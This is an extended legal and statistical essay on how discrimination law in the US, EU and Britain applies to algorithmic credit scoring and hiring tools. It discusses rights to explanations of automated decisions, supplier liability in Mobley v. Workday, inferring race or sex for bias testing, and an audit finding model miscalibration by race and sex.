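An employer cannot use performance that it could assess only after hiring someone to justify a difference in starting pay. The Court of Justice held this in *Brunnhofer* (2001), where a bank had given a male employee a higher monthly supplement than a woman in the same job grade. The bank said that he was the more able employee, as Thompsons' *Brunnhofer v Bank der Osterreichischen Postparkasse AG [2001] IRLR 571* explains. If a model sets a man's starting pay higher because it predicts that he will perform better, the employer has to defend that prediction with what it knew when it appointed him, even if he turns out to be excellent.

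### One better-paid colleague

The joint assessment is based on averages, so it can miss a woman who is underpaid in a category where men and women have the same average pay. Germany's Federal Labour Court made individual claims easier in a ruling on 23 October 2025 (8 AZR 300/24). This account relies on the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary of the court's press release.

The claimant's employer had put a pay dashboard on its intranet to comply with Germany's existing transparency law. She used it to compare herself with male colleagues who earned more than the median for men at their level. The regional court dismissed her claim for the same pay as these men. It held that one man's salary could not support a presumption of discrimination, and that the medians and the size of the male group did not make discrimination overwhelmingly probable.

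The Federal Labour Court rejected that standard as contrary to EU law. A woman only has to show that the employer pays more to one male colleague who does the same work or work of equal value, even if he is the best-paid man in the group. The employer must then prove that it had objective, gender-neutral reasons for the difference, or pay her the same. The court sent the case back for further findings because the employer denied that the men's work was of equal value to hers and criticised her performance.

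One better-paid colleague is very weak statistical evidence of discrimination. Suppose ten men and one woman do the same job, and their pay varies for reasons unrelated to sex. The woman is equally likely to be in any of the eleven places in the pay ranking, so the chance that at least one man earns more than she does is ten in eleven. The ruling is easier to defend as a rule about who has to explain a pay difference. The employer knows why it pays each person what it does, and if it keeps records of its reasons, it should be able to explain them.

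Such a rule would help fewer credit applicants. A woman would have to find a man whom the lender approved and whose finances were materially the same as hers, and applicants rarely see each other's files. Married couples are an exception, but the couples who complained about the Apple Card turned out to have different credit histories.

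## What a refused applicant can find out, and who answers for a bought-in score

A woman whom the hypothetical lender refuses sees only one of its 2,000 decisions. Only the lender's records show the gap of 15 percentage points between men and women and the weight its model gives to income. Even to use the *Danfoss* rule on opaque systems, she must first show a gap.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

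ECOA gives a refused applicant a right to reasons. A lender must tell an applicant the outcome within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses her, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them, according to the CFPB's examiner manual, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026). Congress added this duty in 1976. A Senate report at the time called it "a strong and necessary adjunct to the antidiscrimination purpose" of the statute, and courts have reasoned that lenders who must explain a refusal will be less willing to discriminate.

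A lender cannot just tell a refused applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The July 2026 version of the CFPB's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* requires the lender's reasons to accurately describe the factors the system scored, even if their link to repayment is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that hers was too short. The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help her.

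If a model has fifty inputs, the lender has to choose which few to report. For a scoring system, the commentary lets the lender compare the applicant's points on each factor with either the average among applicants who only just passed or the average among all applicants. It also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results. The two comparisons can rank the factors differently, as in this invented example.

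| Factor | Her points | Average, applicants who just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 | 35 | 15 |
| Payment history | 30 | 35 | 5 | 50 | 20 |
| Years in current job | 10 | 12 | 2 | 14 | 4 |

Income ranks first under one method and payment history under the other. With many more factors, the choice of method could determine whether income appears in the notice.

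Both methods assume that each factor has its own points. Many machine learning models don't assign points to factors, so lenders use a second procedure to estimate how much each input contributed. In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular on complex models, the CFPB warned that these estimates are approximations and that a lender must be able to check their accuracy. It also said that ECOA bars a lender from using a complex model if the lender then can't give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence.

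The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists that circular among the documents withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on how lenders may use the sample refusal forms. The withdrawal seems to have changed the law very little. Neither the statute nor Regulation B makes an exception for complex models, and the current commentary still contains the main passages the circular relied on. A lender that cannot give accurate reasons is therefore still breaking the rule, although it may be less worried about CFPB enforcement.

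If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a separate notice disclosing any credit score the lender relied on and up to four key factors that lowered it (five in some cases). The lender must still give the reasons that ECOA requires. According to the Federal Register notice (2024) that published the 2023 circular, ECOA's duties bind only creditors, while the Fair Credit Reporting Act also binds employers, landlords and insurers that use such reports. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), a borrower refused after a lender reviews her rental history has different rights depending on how the lender obtained it. The Federal Reserve had warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies.

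Colorado will require more from 1 January 2027, when banks must disclose that they use AI in decisions about customers, show a refused applicant all the data the AI used and let her correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection.

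A notice that gives "income" as the reason for refusal helps the applicant, because an American claimant has to identify a particular practice. But it doesn't show her how the lender treated anyone else. If she sues, she can demand the lender's records, but first she must allege enough facts to make her claim plausible, and the facts she lacks are in those records. If she waits, the records may be gone, because Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep application records for only 25 months, while ECOA gives her five years to sue.

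### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

In the European Union, a refused applicant can get information mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. They are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

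A German lender refused credit to a person known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA, the country's largest credit information agency, supplied a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to delete entries that OQ said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. When the data protection authority in Hesse declined to act, OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

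If SCHUFA was right that it had decided nothing, it owed OQ no explanation, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, the Court of Justice closed this gap. It held that an agency that produces a score automatically is itself making an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to contract with the person. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of German practice, in which an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost every case.

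The Court left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law validly authorised this kind of scoring. Under the Court's test, if one bank refuses everyone below a certain score and another treats the same score as one factor among ten, the agency has made a decision about the first bank's applicants but perhaps not about the second's. The agency may not know how each bank uses the score.

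### Dun & Bradstreet: a phone contract for ten euros

The SCHUFA ruling settled who owes the explanation but not what it must contain. The second question arose in Austria, where a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the company that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy.

CK won an order for disclosure from the data protection authority, and in 2019 a federal court held that the company had broken the GDPR. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not explain her score. She then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment, but the city thought the company had already disclosed enough. When she challenged this in a Vienna court, the judges noticed that the score the company had disclosed to her indicated very good credit, although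 the assessment behind the refusal had rated her not creditworthy enough for a payment of 10 euros a month.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said CK needed the personal data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different answers got the same value. The expert said the company should also supply the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

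In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a person has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. A company that claims trade secrecy, or wants to protect other people's data, must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out the Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

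This is more than an American refusal notice provides. A lender that follows the judgment might tell a woman that it would have approved her with 4,000 euros more income, while ECOA requires only the word "income". The explanation would be most valuable if the company showed how changing her sex would affect the result. If it showed that a man with otherwise identical data would have passed, she would have most of what she needs to prove direct discrimination. That is a realistic possibility in CK's case, because the expert's examples of the data behind her score were date of birth, address and sex. The case was about data protection, so the Court had no reason to address how equality law would apply.

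The judgment is less useful for claims of indirect discrimination. CK has a right to an explanation of her own result, but knowing exactly how income affected it would not tell her how many women the same rule excludes. The year of scores that the expert wanted might have shown this, if it had included each person's sex. The Court left decisions about access to other people's data to the national court or authority.

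A lender may also avoid Article 22 by having an employee genuinely consider each application. The consumer credit directive that took effect in November 2026 partly covers this case. Its Article 18 lets a consumer ask the lender for a clear explanation whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a person also took part.

### When only the defendant has the figures

Two rulings on employment suggest what an EU court would do with an applicant who still has no group data.

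Galina Meister, a systems engineer born in Russia, answered a German company's advertisement for an experienced software developer. The company twice rejected her without an interview, the second time after advertising the post again. She believed the reason was her sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked to see the file of whoever got the job. In *Meister*, the Court of Justice held that she had no right to see it, but let the national court count the company's silence in her favour, along with her qualifications for the job and the two refusals to interview her. Even so, Germany's Federal Labour Court rejected her claim in 2013.

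*Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019) is more useful. Austrian law let universities employ staff on successive fixed-term contracts for up to six years if they worked full time and eight if they worked part time. A researcher at the Medical University of Vienna argued that the longer period disadvantaged women because more of them work part time. She had no figures on the university staff affected by the rule, so she relied on statistics for the whole Austrian labour market. The Court of Justice held that general statistics can be enough to establish a prima facie case if the claimant cannot get specific figures on the affected group, or can get them only with difficulty.

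Together with the data protection rulings, this gives the refused woman a workable way to challenge the decision. She can obtain an explanation that her income was too low, show from official statistics that women earn less than men, and argue that giving heavy weight to income puts women at a particular disadvantage. The lender would then have to justify the rule or prove from its own records that no such disadvantage exists. *Schuch-Ghannadan* interpreted the directive on sex equality at work, but the burden of proof in the directive on services is worded almost identically.

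The route works for income because there are national statistics on it. Nobody publishes figures on how men and women differ in, say, the number of apps on their phones, let alone in a combination of fifty inputs. A claimant facing a model that uses such inputs would depend on a regulator, an equality body or court-ordered disclosure.

### Britain after the 2025 Act

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D. Under the old rule, a significant decision made solely by automated means was unlawful unless an exception applied. Now a lender may generally make such decisions if it provides safeguards. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, which includes ethnicity, religion and health but not sex or age.

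The safeguards require the lender to give the applicant information about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and have a person intervene if she asks. She also still has a right to meaningful information about the logic, although under the Act the lender only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search for her data. British courts may take *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account but do not have to follow them, because the Court of Justice decided both after Brexit.

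A British applicant may therefore be entitled to a less detailed explanation than an Austrian applicant. British law also has no equivalent of ECOA's duty to state the principal reasons for a refusal. Until Parliament abolished the procedure in 2014, an applicant could send the lender a statutory list of questions, and a court could draw conclusions from evasive answers. She can still write and ask, but she can't count on a court to hold silence against the lender after *Efobi*, where Royal Mail did not call as witnesses the people who had turned the postman down.

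A woman refused credit has a stronger case if she knows that income was the reason. British tribunals already accept without statistics that childcare falls mainly on women, so a court should accept official figures on women's lower earnings at least as readily.

### Mobley v. Workday

CK's phone operator had bought its assessment from another company, as many lenders and employers do. The buyer generally remains responsible for its own decision. It is less clear whether the supplier is also liable, and the main American test of supplier liability concerns jobs.

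Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to receive and screen applications. All of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, under Title VII and the federal statutes on age and disability discrimination at work.

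Those statutes bind employers, employment agencies and unions. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it did not show that Workday was any of these. He amended it, and in July 2024 she let part of the case proceed. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, since he had not alleged that it found workers for employers. But all three statutes define an employer to include its agents. Mobley claimed that Workday was liable as an agent, not as his employer, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Judge Lin accepted that this could be right if employers had handed Workday's software their traditional task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims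 proceed.

On that reasoning, a company that sold an employer a spreadsheet would not be the employer's agent, even if the employer used it to sort candidates. The agency theory is plausible but unsettled. An agent normally acts under its principal's control, and an employer that subscribes to Workday has little say in how the company builds its models. The court also assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, and Workday disputes how much its software decides.

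In May 2025 Judge Lin preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claim, which allows other applicants to be told of the case and join it. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were denied a recommendation by the system, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. Workday objected that the applicants had sought different jobs from different employers, each of which used the software in its own way. The judge replied that they all shared the central issue of whether the system disadvantages applicants over 40. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that Workday can contest the grouping again after the two sides have exchanged evidence. The group could be very large, since Workday told the court that employers had rejected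 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period.

Workday next argued that the age statute lets only employees, not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, but neither covers California. Workday also invoked *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. According to HR Dive, Judge Lin ruled in 2026 that *Loper Bright* did not undermine an earlier decision from her own district in favour of applicants. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately. Evidence was still being gathered, so she thought an appeal would not end the case any sooner, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

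Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* collects reports of other rulings in 2026, some favoring Mobley and others Workday. In January the judge said the evidence indicated that Mobley's lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", and questioned whether they could represent a class. On 22 June she let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there. By early July no court had decided whether the software disadvantages anyone.

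The most important ruling on evidence came on 1 June, when the court held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, so the company did not have to hand it over. Privilege does not normally cover underlying facts, and the plaintiffs can still seek application records and have their own expert analyse them, but that costs far more than reading the existing results. A lender that runs its fairness tests through its lawyers could make the same argument. Regulation B has a separate privilege for lenders' self-tests, but it does not cover analysis of ordinary loan files.

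### Would the same theory reach a credit score?

Under ECOA, a creditor is someone who regularly participates in the credit decision, including by setting the terms, according to the CFPB's manual. ECOA's definition does not include the reference to agents on which Mobley relies. The official commentary applies the participation test to an investor who influences the decision by indicating whether it would buy the loan. It also applies the ban on discrimination to car dealers and estate agents who only pass applications on to lenders.

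One could argue that a company whose score automatically triggers a refusal participates in the decision at least as much as such an investor. The argument is strongest for a platform that sets the approval criteria and runs the applications for a partner bank, and weak for a company that sells the same score to hundreds of lenders, each of which picks its own cut-off. The people in the commentary's examples all took part in the particular transaction, and Black and colleagues describe companies that only sell scores as outside ECOA. A claimant would normally have to sue the lender, which would have to defend a formula it may never have seen.

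Regulation B makes lenders partly responsible for bought-in systems. A lender may build a model on data pooled from several companies, but must validate it on its own data, once that data is available, for the model to count as statistically sound. Only a statistically sound model may use age as an input. This duty concerns accuracy, and a score that predicts well for a lender's customers can still produce a large disparity between groups.

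The position under SCHUFA is almost the opposite, because the company that produces the score can be the decision-maker. It must then explain the score and have a lawful basis for producing it, and a person harmed by a breach can claim compensation from it. But this liability arises under data protection law. The EU directives on services apply to those who provide goods or services to the public, and a scoring company could say that it serves lenders, not the people it scores. The Finnish Ombudsman took the lender to the tribunal, although an outside service had reportedly calculated the score.

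The Equality Act deals with suppliers through its rules on agents. Under section 109, a lender is liable for what its agent does with the lender's authority, even if the lender didn't know about it or approve it. A lender can avoid liability for an employee's discrimination by showing that it took all reasonable steps to prevent it, but this defence doesn't cover agents. Section 110 makes the agent liable as well.

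Most scoring companies are probably not agents in this sense. In *Kemeh v Ministry of Defence* (2014), an army cook sued the ministry over racist abuse by a catering contractor's employee. The Court of Appeal held that the employee did not become the ministry's agent merely because her work benefited it. By the same reasoning, a company that calculates a score and sends it to the lender is an independent supplier. It looks more like an agent if it also issues refusals in the lender's name. Section 112 separately forbids knowingly helping someone to discriminate, but a supplier that has never tested its score by sex or race can deny that it knew.

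This could leave a gap in claims of direct discrimination. In *Reynolds*, the case about tainted reports from colleagues, the Court of Appeal told claimants to bring their claim against whoever supplied the tainted information. If the supplier is an outside company that is neither an agent nor a knowing helper, the applicant may have nobody to sue, and the lender could say that it relied on the score in good faith. That defence should fail if sex is an input, because the lender is then applying a criterion that treats men and women differently, as Eastleigh council did at its swimming pool. It is more likely to succeed if the score's bias comes from other people's past decisions. The applicant would then be left with a claim for indirect discrimination, and the lender would have to justify a score whose workings only its supplier knows.

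## Using race or sex data to correct a model

Whether a lender builds or buys its credit score, it needs to know applicants' race and sex to find out how the score affects women or black applicants. It also needs that information at some stage to narrow a gap between groups. But a lender may not treat applicants differently because of their race or sex, so whether a correction is legal depends on how the lender uses the data.

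| Use of race or sex data | United States | Great Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a finished model | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful, with strict conditions for data on ethnicity |
| Choosing between models that do not use the characteristic | Common, but open to challenge | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Training a model with the characteristic, then ignoring it in decisions | Unsettled, and most lenders avoid it | Unsettled | Unsettled |
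| Using the characteristic in individual decisions, or setting separate cut-offs | Unlawful, with narrow exceptions | Unlawful unless it qualifies as positive action | Unlawful unless national law permits it as positive action |

### Learning or guessing who the applicants are

Federal law requires American mortgage lenders to ask applicants about race and sex. For most other loans, Regulation B generally forbids the question. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, describe this as a ban on collecting the data, while Black and colleagues write that lenders may collect it. The accounts differ because an exception lets lenders ask when they use the answers to test their own compliance and tell applicants that replying is optional. Few lenders seem to use the exception, and most guess applicants' race and sex instead.

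The standard method for estimating race, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a surname with an address. Census figures show how people with a given surname divide among racial groups, and what share of each group lives in a given neighbourhood. Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are black and half are white. Her neighbourhood has 8 of every 100,000 black Americans but only 2 of every 100,000 white Americans. The address raises the odds that she is black from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. An analyst can then count her as 0.8 of a black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. Lenders can guess sex from first names in a similar way.

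The CFPB published a paper on BISG in 2014, and lenders took it as a sign that regulators would accept the method. Black and colleagues think this gave lenders a reason not to ask people directly about their race. Nothing comparable exists for most other characteristics, such as disability.

Wrong guesses about race or sex usually make a gap in approval rates look smaller. Suppose the invented lender, which approves 60% of men and 45% of women, guesses sex from first names and is right 85% of the time for each. The people it labels as men then have an approval rate of 57.75%, and those it labels as women 47.25%. The measured gap shrinks from 15 points to 10.5, and the adverse impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule. This assumes the errors are unrelated to creditworthiness. If BISG mostly misses black applicants who live in rich white neighbourhoods, it could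 exaggerate the gap instead.

In Europe the main constraint is data protection law, which treats ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation as sensitive but not sex or age. Inferring a sensitive trait from other data does not avoid the rules, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that they also cover data that reveal such a trait indirectly. British law has a provision, noted by Sargeant and Magnusson, that lets organisations process sensitive data to monitor equality between groups, but it does not cover using the data to make decisions about a particular person.

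The EU's AI Act of 2024 originally allowed only providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems for scoring individuals' creditworthiness, to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, replaced that permission with a new Article 4a, which also covers companies that deploy high-risk systems, like a bank using a bought-in score, and companies that provide or deploy other AI systems. Companies may process sensitive data only as far as "strictly necessary" for this purpose, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. They must control and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The European Commission had proposed the looser standard of "necessary", according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*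 (2026), but Parliament and the Council both made it stricter.

The condition against sharing the data with other parties could make it harder to hire an outside auditor. A lender that deletes the data after fixing its model, as also required, may have little evidence left if an applicant sues over the old model.

Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, several of whom are data scientists at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, ask in *Fair Enough?* (2023) whether developers should record sensitive traits only to test for bias. They cite the concern that people are reluctant to share such information. Article 4a allows companies to record these traits for this purpose, but its wider permission creates no duty to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have that duty from 2 December 2027.

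### Choosing a model by its results for each group

Testing a finished model changes nobody's treatment, and equality law in all three systems allows it. Sargeant and Magnusson stress that Britain has no general ban on knowing or considering a protected characteristic. American lenders are more nervous about testing. When the CFPB proposed to remove disparate impact from Regulation B, a few commenters asked it to clarify whether lenders could still use proxy analysis to check their compliance. A lawyer whom Black and colleagues interviewed said that testing without a legal mandate could add to a firm's legal risk. A plaintiff could use a record of a disparity that the lender found but did not correct.

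Acting on the results is harder still. Many American lenders separate the staff who build a model from the staff who test it, and only the testers have data on race. At some firms, the builders may not see the test results. One engineer described colleagues being told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Several participants thought that the arrangement works badly for complex models.

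Some firms have loosened the separation between model builders and racial data. At one, builders can run an automatic tool that estimates a model's bias without revealing anyone's race. The firm limits the number of runs because someone who tried 150 variations could begin to infer the hidden data. Other firms train many models without race and use racial data only to choose among the finished ones. One participant's legal department approved this because the data never influenced how any single model was fitted.

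A British court would probably accept this kind of selection. The invented lender's second model gives income less weight and approves 40 fewer men and 40 more women than the first. A man it refuses would have to compare himself with a woman who has the same income and payment history, and the model would refuse her too. He could cite *CHEZ* and argue that the lender chose the model for reasons relating to sex. The lender would answer that section 19 of the Equality Act requires it to consider less harmful alternatives, which it could hardly do without looking at their effects on women. That answer seems good if the two models perform equally well, but weaker if the lender accepts a worse model to reach a target for women.

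### New Haven's discarded exams

The US Supreme Court has decided a case close to this problem. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, held exams to choose new fire lieutenants and captains. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. Local rules limited promotion to the top scorers, so no black candidate could have filled a vacancy at either rank. The city feared a disparate impact claim and threw out the results. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed then sued.

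In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court held 5–4 that the city had violated Title VII's ban on disparate treatment by discarding the results because of the race of the people who did well. An employer may do that only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The pass rate for black candidates was only 54% of the rate for white candidates, which established a prima facie case of disparate impact but did not meet that standard. The exams were related to the job, and the city had no strong evidence of an equally valid alternative with a smaller disparity.

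Justice Scalia agreed and added that disparate impact law might itself violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because it requires employers to look at results by race and make decisions based on them. The CFPB made a similar argument about credit in 2026. It was concerned that the threat of disparate impact liability leads lenders to consider prohibited characteristics when they design their policies, which is what ECOA was meant to stop.

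Several replies are available:

- Disparate impact law does not require equal results, since a lender can justify a gap by business necessity.
- *Ricci* concerned people who had already studied for an exam and passed it. The Court said that an employer may consider, before it gives a test, how to design one that is fair to people of every race. A lender choosing next year's model is closer to that situation.
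- In *Inclusive Communities*, six years later, the Court said that housing authorities may use race-neutral means to promote integration, and that being aware of race does not make such a policy unlawful.
- Justice Ginsburg, who dissented in *Ricci*, argued that Congress meant the two rules to serve the same end. On her view, an employer that drops a test because it has good reason to doubt that the test is valid is not discriminating by race.

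The reply about timing is strong but incomplete. A lender knows that if it replaces its model, some people will be denied loans they would otherwise have received, even if it can't yet name them. But when two models perform equally well, those people had no better claim to the first model than others had to the second. The lender may have the first only because of the random numbers that started its training. Scalia's objection has more force when a lender gives up accuracy to reach a particular ratio.

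The 2026 amendment to Regulation B also weakens the lender's position. Under *Ricci*, an employer can defend a race-conscious correction by showing that it faced liability for disparate impact. If ECOA imposes no such liability, a lender making personal loans may have to rely on state law for that defence. A mortgage lender can still rely on the Fair Housing Act.

### Training with race or sex

Researchers have developed methods that use race or sex data to train a model but not to score applicants. An engineer at one firm told Black and colleagues that it had used a pair of competing networks. Typically, one network predicts default and the other predicts race from the first network's output. Training penalises the first network whenever the second predicts race correctly. The engineer found this far more effective than removing one input at a time.

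Most lenders won't use demographic data to build a model, even to reduce discrimination. A lawyer at one bank said that people in the industry do not think they can. Black and colleagues disagree with this reading of the law and think it makes lenders rely on inferior methods. The statute does not settle which reading is right. Regulation B forbids considering a prohibited basis in a system for evaluating creditworthiness, and a court could decide that training a model on that data counts as considering it, or that only scoring applicants with it does. Sargeant and Magnusson suggest that in Britain, including a protected characteristic may be lawful if it improves accuracy without leading to less favourable treatment, but they note that no legal guidance exists.

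In 2011 the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor described a simpler method that shows why someone might want race in the training data. In the earlier example of the firm that underpaid one ethnic group, removing ethnicity from the model raised the value of a year's experience from 100 to 115. The firm could instead fit the model with ethnicity and then treat every worker as a member of the better-paid group, which would return the value to 100.

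This stops an input from acting as a proxy for race or sex, but it does not make the forecasts accurate for each group. In credit, the two aims can conflict.

### An audit of 79,251 loans

Coots and colleagues looked for errors of the second kind. They studied a large American online platform that approves and prices personal loans automatically, without using race or sex. Unlike most outside researchers, they had every variable the platform's model used. Their main data covered 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019, with each borrower's monthly repayments. The platform had inferred borrowers' race using BISG and their sex from their first names.

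The researchers measured how much the lender earned from each group using the internal rate of return, the yearly discount rate at which the repayments are worth exactly the sum lent. The economist Gary Becker proposed the idea behind this comparison. If a lender prices risk accurately in a competitive market, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable, because riskier borrowers pay more interest. If one group's loans earn more, the lender has probably overcharged that group for its risk.

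| Borrowers | Annual return to the lender | Share who defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% | 13.4% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% | 10.6% to 12.4% |
| Men | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Women | 9.1% | 10.5% |

Default rates alone would not have answered the question. Suppose a lender predicts risk perfectly and approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10%. Half the men it approves have a risk of 3% and half have a risk of 9%, while all the women it approves have a risk of 3%. The approved men default at 6% and the approved women at 3%, although both groups faced the same cut-off. Someone who looked only at defaults might conclude that the lender had been lenient with men. Comparing profits avoids most of this problem, because an accurate lender charges the riskier men more.

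The platform also does not seem to have deliberately accepted lower returns from some groups. It sets a target return for each loan that rises with risk, and the average targets for black borrowers and men were among the highest. Nor do the gaps seem to exist because these borrowers shopped around more and accepted only the best offers. The gaps remained when the researchers estimated what returns would have been if every approved applicant had taken the first offer.

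The more likely cause was poor calibration. A model is calibrated if about 10% of the people it rates at a 10% risk of default do default, and likewise at other levels of risk. It can be calibrated overall but wrong for each group. In the earlier example, where 11% of men and 9% of women default, a risk of 10% for everyone is right on average but too low for the men and too high for the women. If both are charged the same interest rate, the lender earns more from the women.

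The platform would not release its risk scores, so the researchers trained their own model on the same variables. The model underestimated the risk of black borrowers, slightly overestimated that of women, and was well calibrated for the other groups. As a check that did not depend on this model, the researchers compared default rates among borrowers charged the same interest rate. Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

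When the researchers added race and sex as inputs, the errors disappeared. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks borrowers, barely moved, from 0.665 to 0.667. A lender that watched only that number would have seen no reason to make the change. But the change would have affected who got loans:

- The approval rate would fall by about 3 percentage points for black applicants and 0.5 points for men.
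- It would rise by about 1.5 points for women and 1 point for white, Hispanic and Asian applicants.
- Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for black borrowers and 0.3 points for men, and hardly change for the rest.

Leaving sex out of the model therefore reduces lending to women, but leaving race out helps black applicants. Coots and colleagues present ignoring race and sex as being in conflict with charging equally risky people the same price. They say that American lenders could not lawfully use the corrected model. A British lender could not use sex in this way either, and *Test-Achats* likewise prevents insurers in the EU from charging safer women less because of their sex.

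The results also make approval rates harder to use, because a lender can underestimate black applicants' risk even while approving them less often than white applicants. Someone who looks only at the adverse impact ratio would recommend that this lender approve more black applicants, even though approving fewer would increase its profit. Pope and Sydnor's method would probably make the lender's underestimate larger, because it would stop the other inputs from picking up part of the racial difference in defaults.

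The black borrowers in the audit's data paid slightly higher interest than white borrowers on average, 20.2% compared with 19.4%. They paid less only relative to how often they defaulted, so the audit does not show that black Americans generally get cheap credit. The researchers could not say why the model missed part of these borrowers' default risk. One possibility they mention is that some borrowers have fewer friends and relatives who can help them through a bad month.

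The design has other limits. It tests prices but not approvals, so profits would look equal even if a lender turned away black applicants at random, as long as it priced the remaining loans fairly. The data come from one platform. The guesses about race and sex contain errors, and the platform could not assign a race to 15% of borrowers or a sex to 17%. Borrowers were repaying these loans during the pandemic, which no model built in 2019 could have foreseen and which may have hit some groups harder. Other studies cited in the paper found similar errors in ordinary credit scores for black borrowers and for women, so the pattern is probably not peculiar to this lender or period, though the sizes of the effects may be.

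The legal premise is weaker than the statistics. The researchers treat a price gap that creditworthiness cannot explain as a disparate impact, and cite a court that refused to let a lender justify higher prices by "market forces". No court had applied this reasoning to an algorithm's prices, and the reasoning works only if ECOA or another statute covers disparate impact.

### Separate cut-offs and positive action

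A lender could also keep its model unchanged and set different cut-offs for men and women. The hypothetical lender could approve 525 men and 525 women by accepting somewhat riskier women and refusing somewhat safer men. Some men would then be refused a loan that a woman with the same score would get. In all three legal systems, this is discrimination against those men unless an exception applies.

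ECOA's exception is the special purpose credit program, which lets a lender reserve credit for a group with special social needs. Regulation B used to let a for-profit lender define the group by race or sex if it had a written plan and people in the group would probably get no credit, or worse terms, under the lender's usual standards. Since the 2026 amendment, for-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). They may still use religion, marital status, age or public assistance income under stricter conditions, and the rules for government and non-profit programs have not changed.

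In *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and its co-plaintiffs argue in their complaint that the amendment "effectively eliminates" a right that Congress gave these lenders. That somewhat overstates the change, since some grounds remain. But the statute expressly allows for-profit programs, and the CFPB has removed the grounds that matter most to the groups the plaintiffs want to help.

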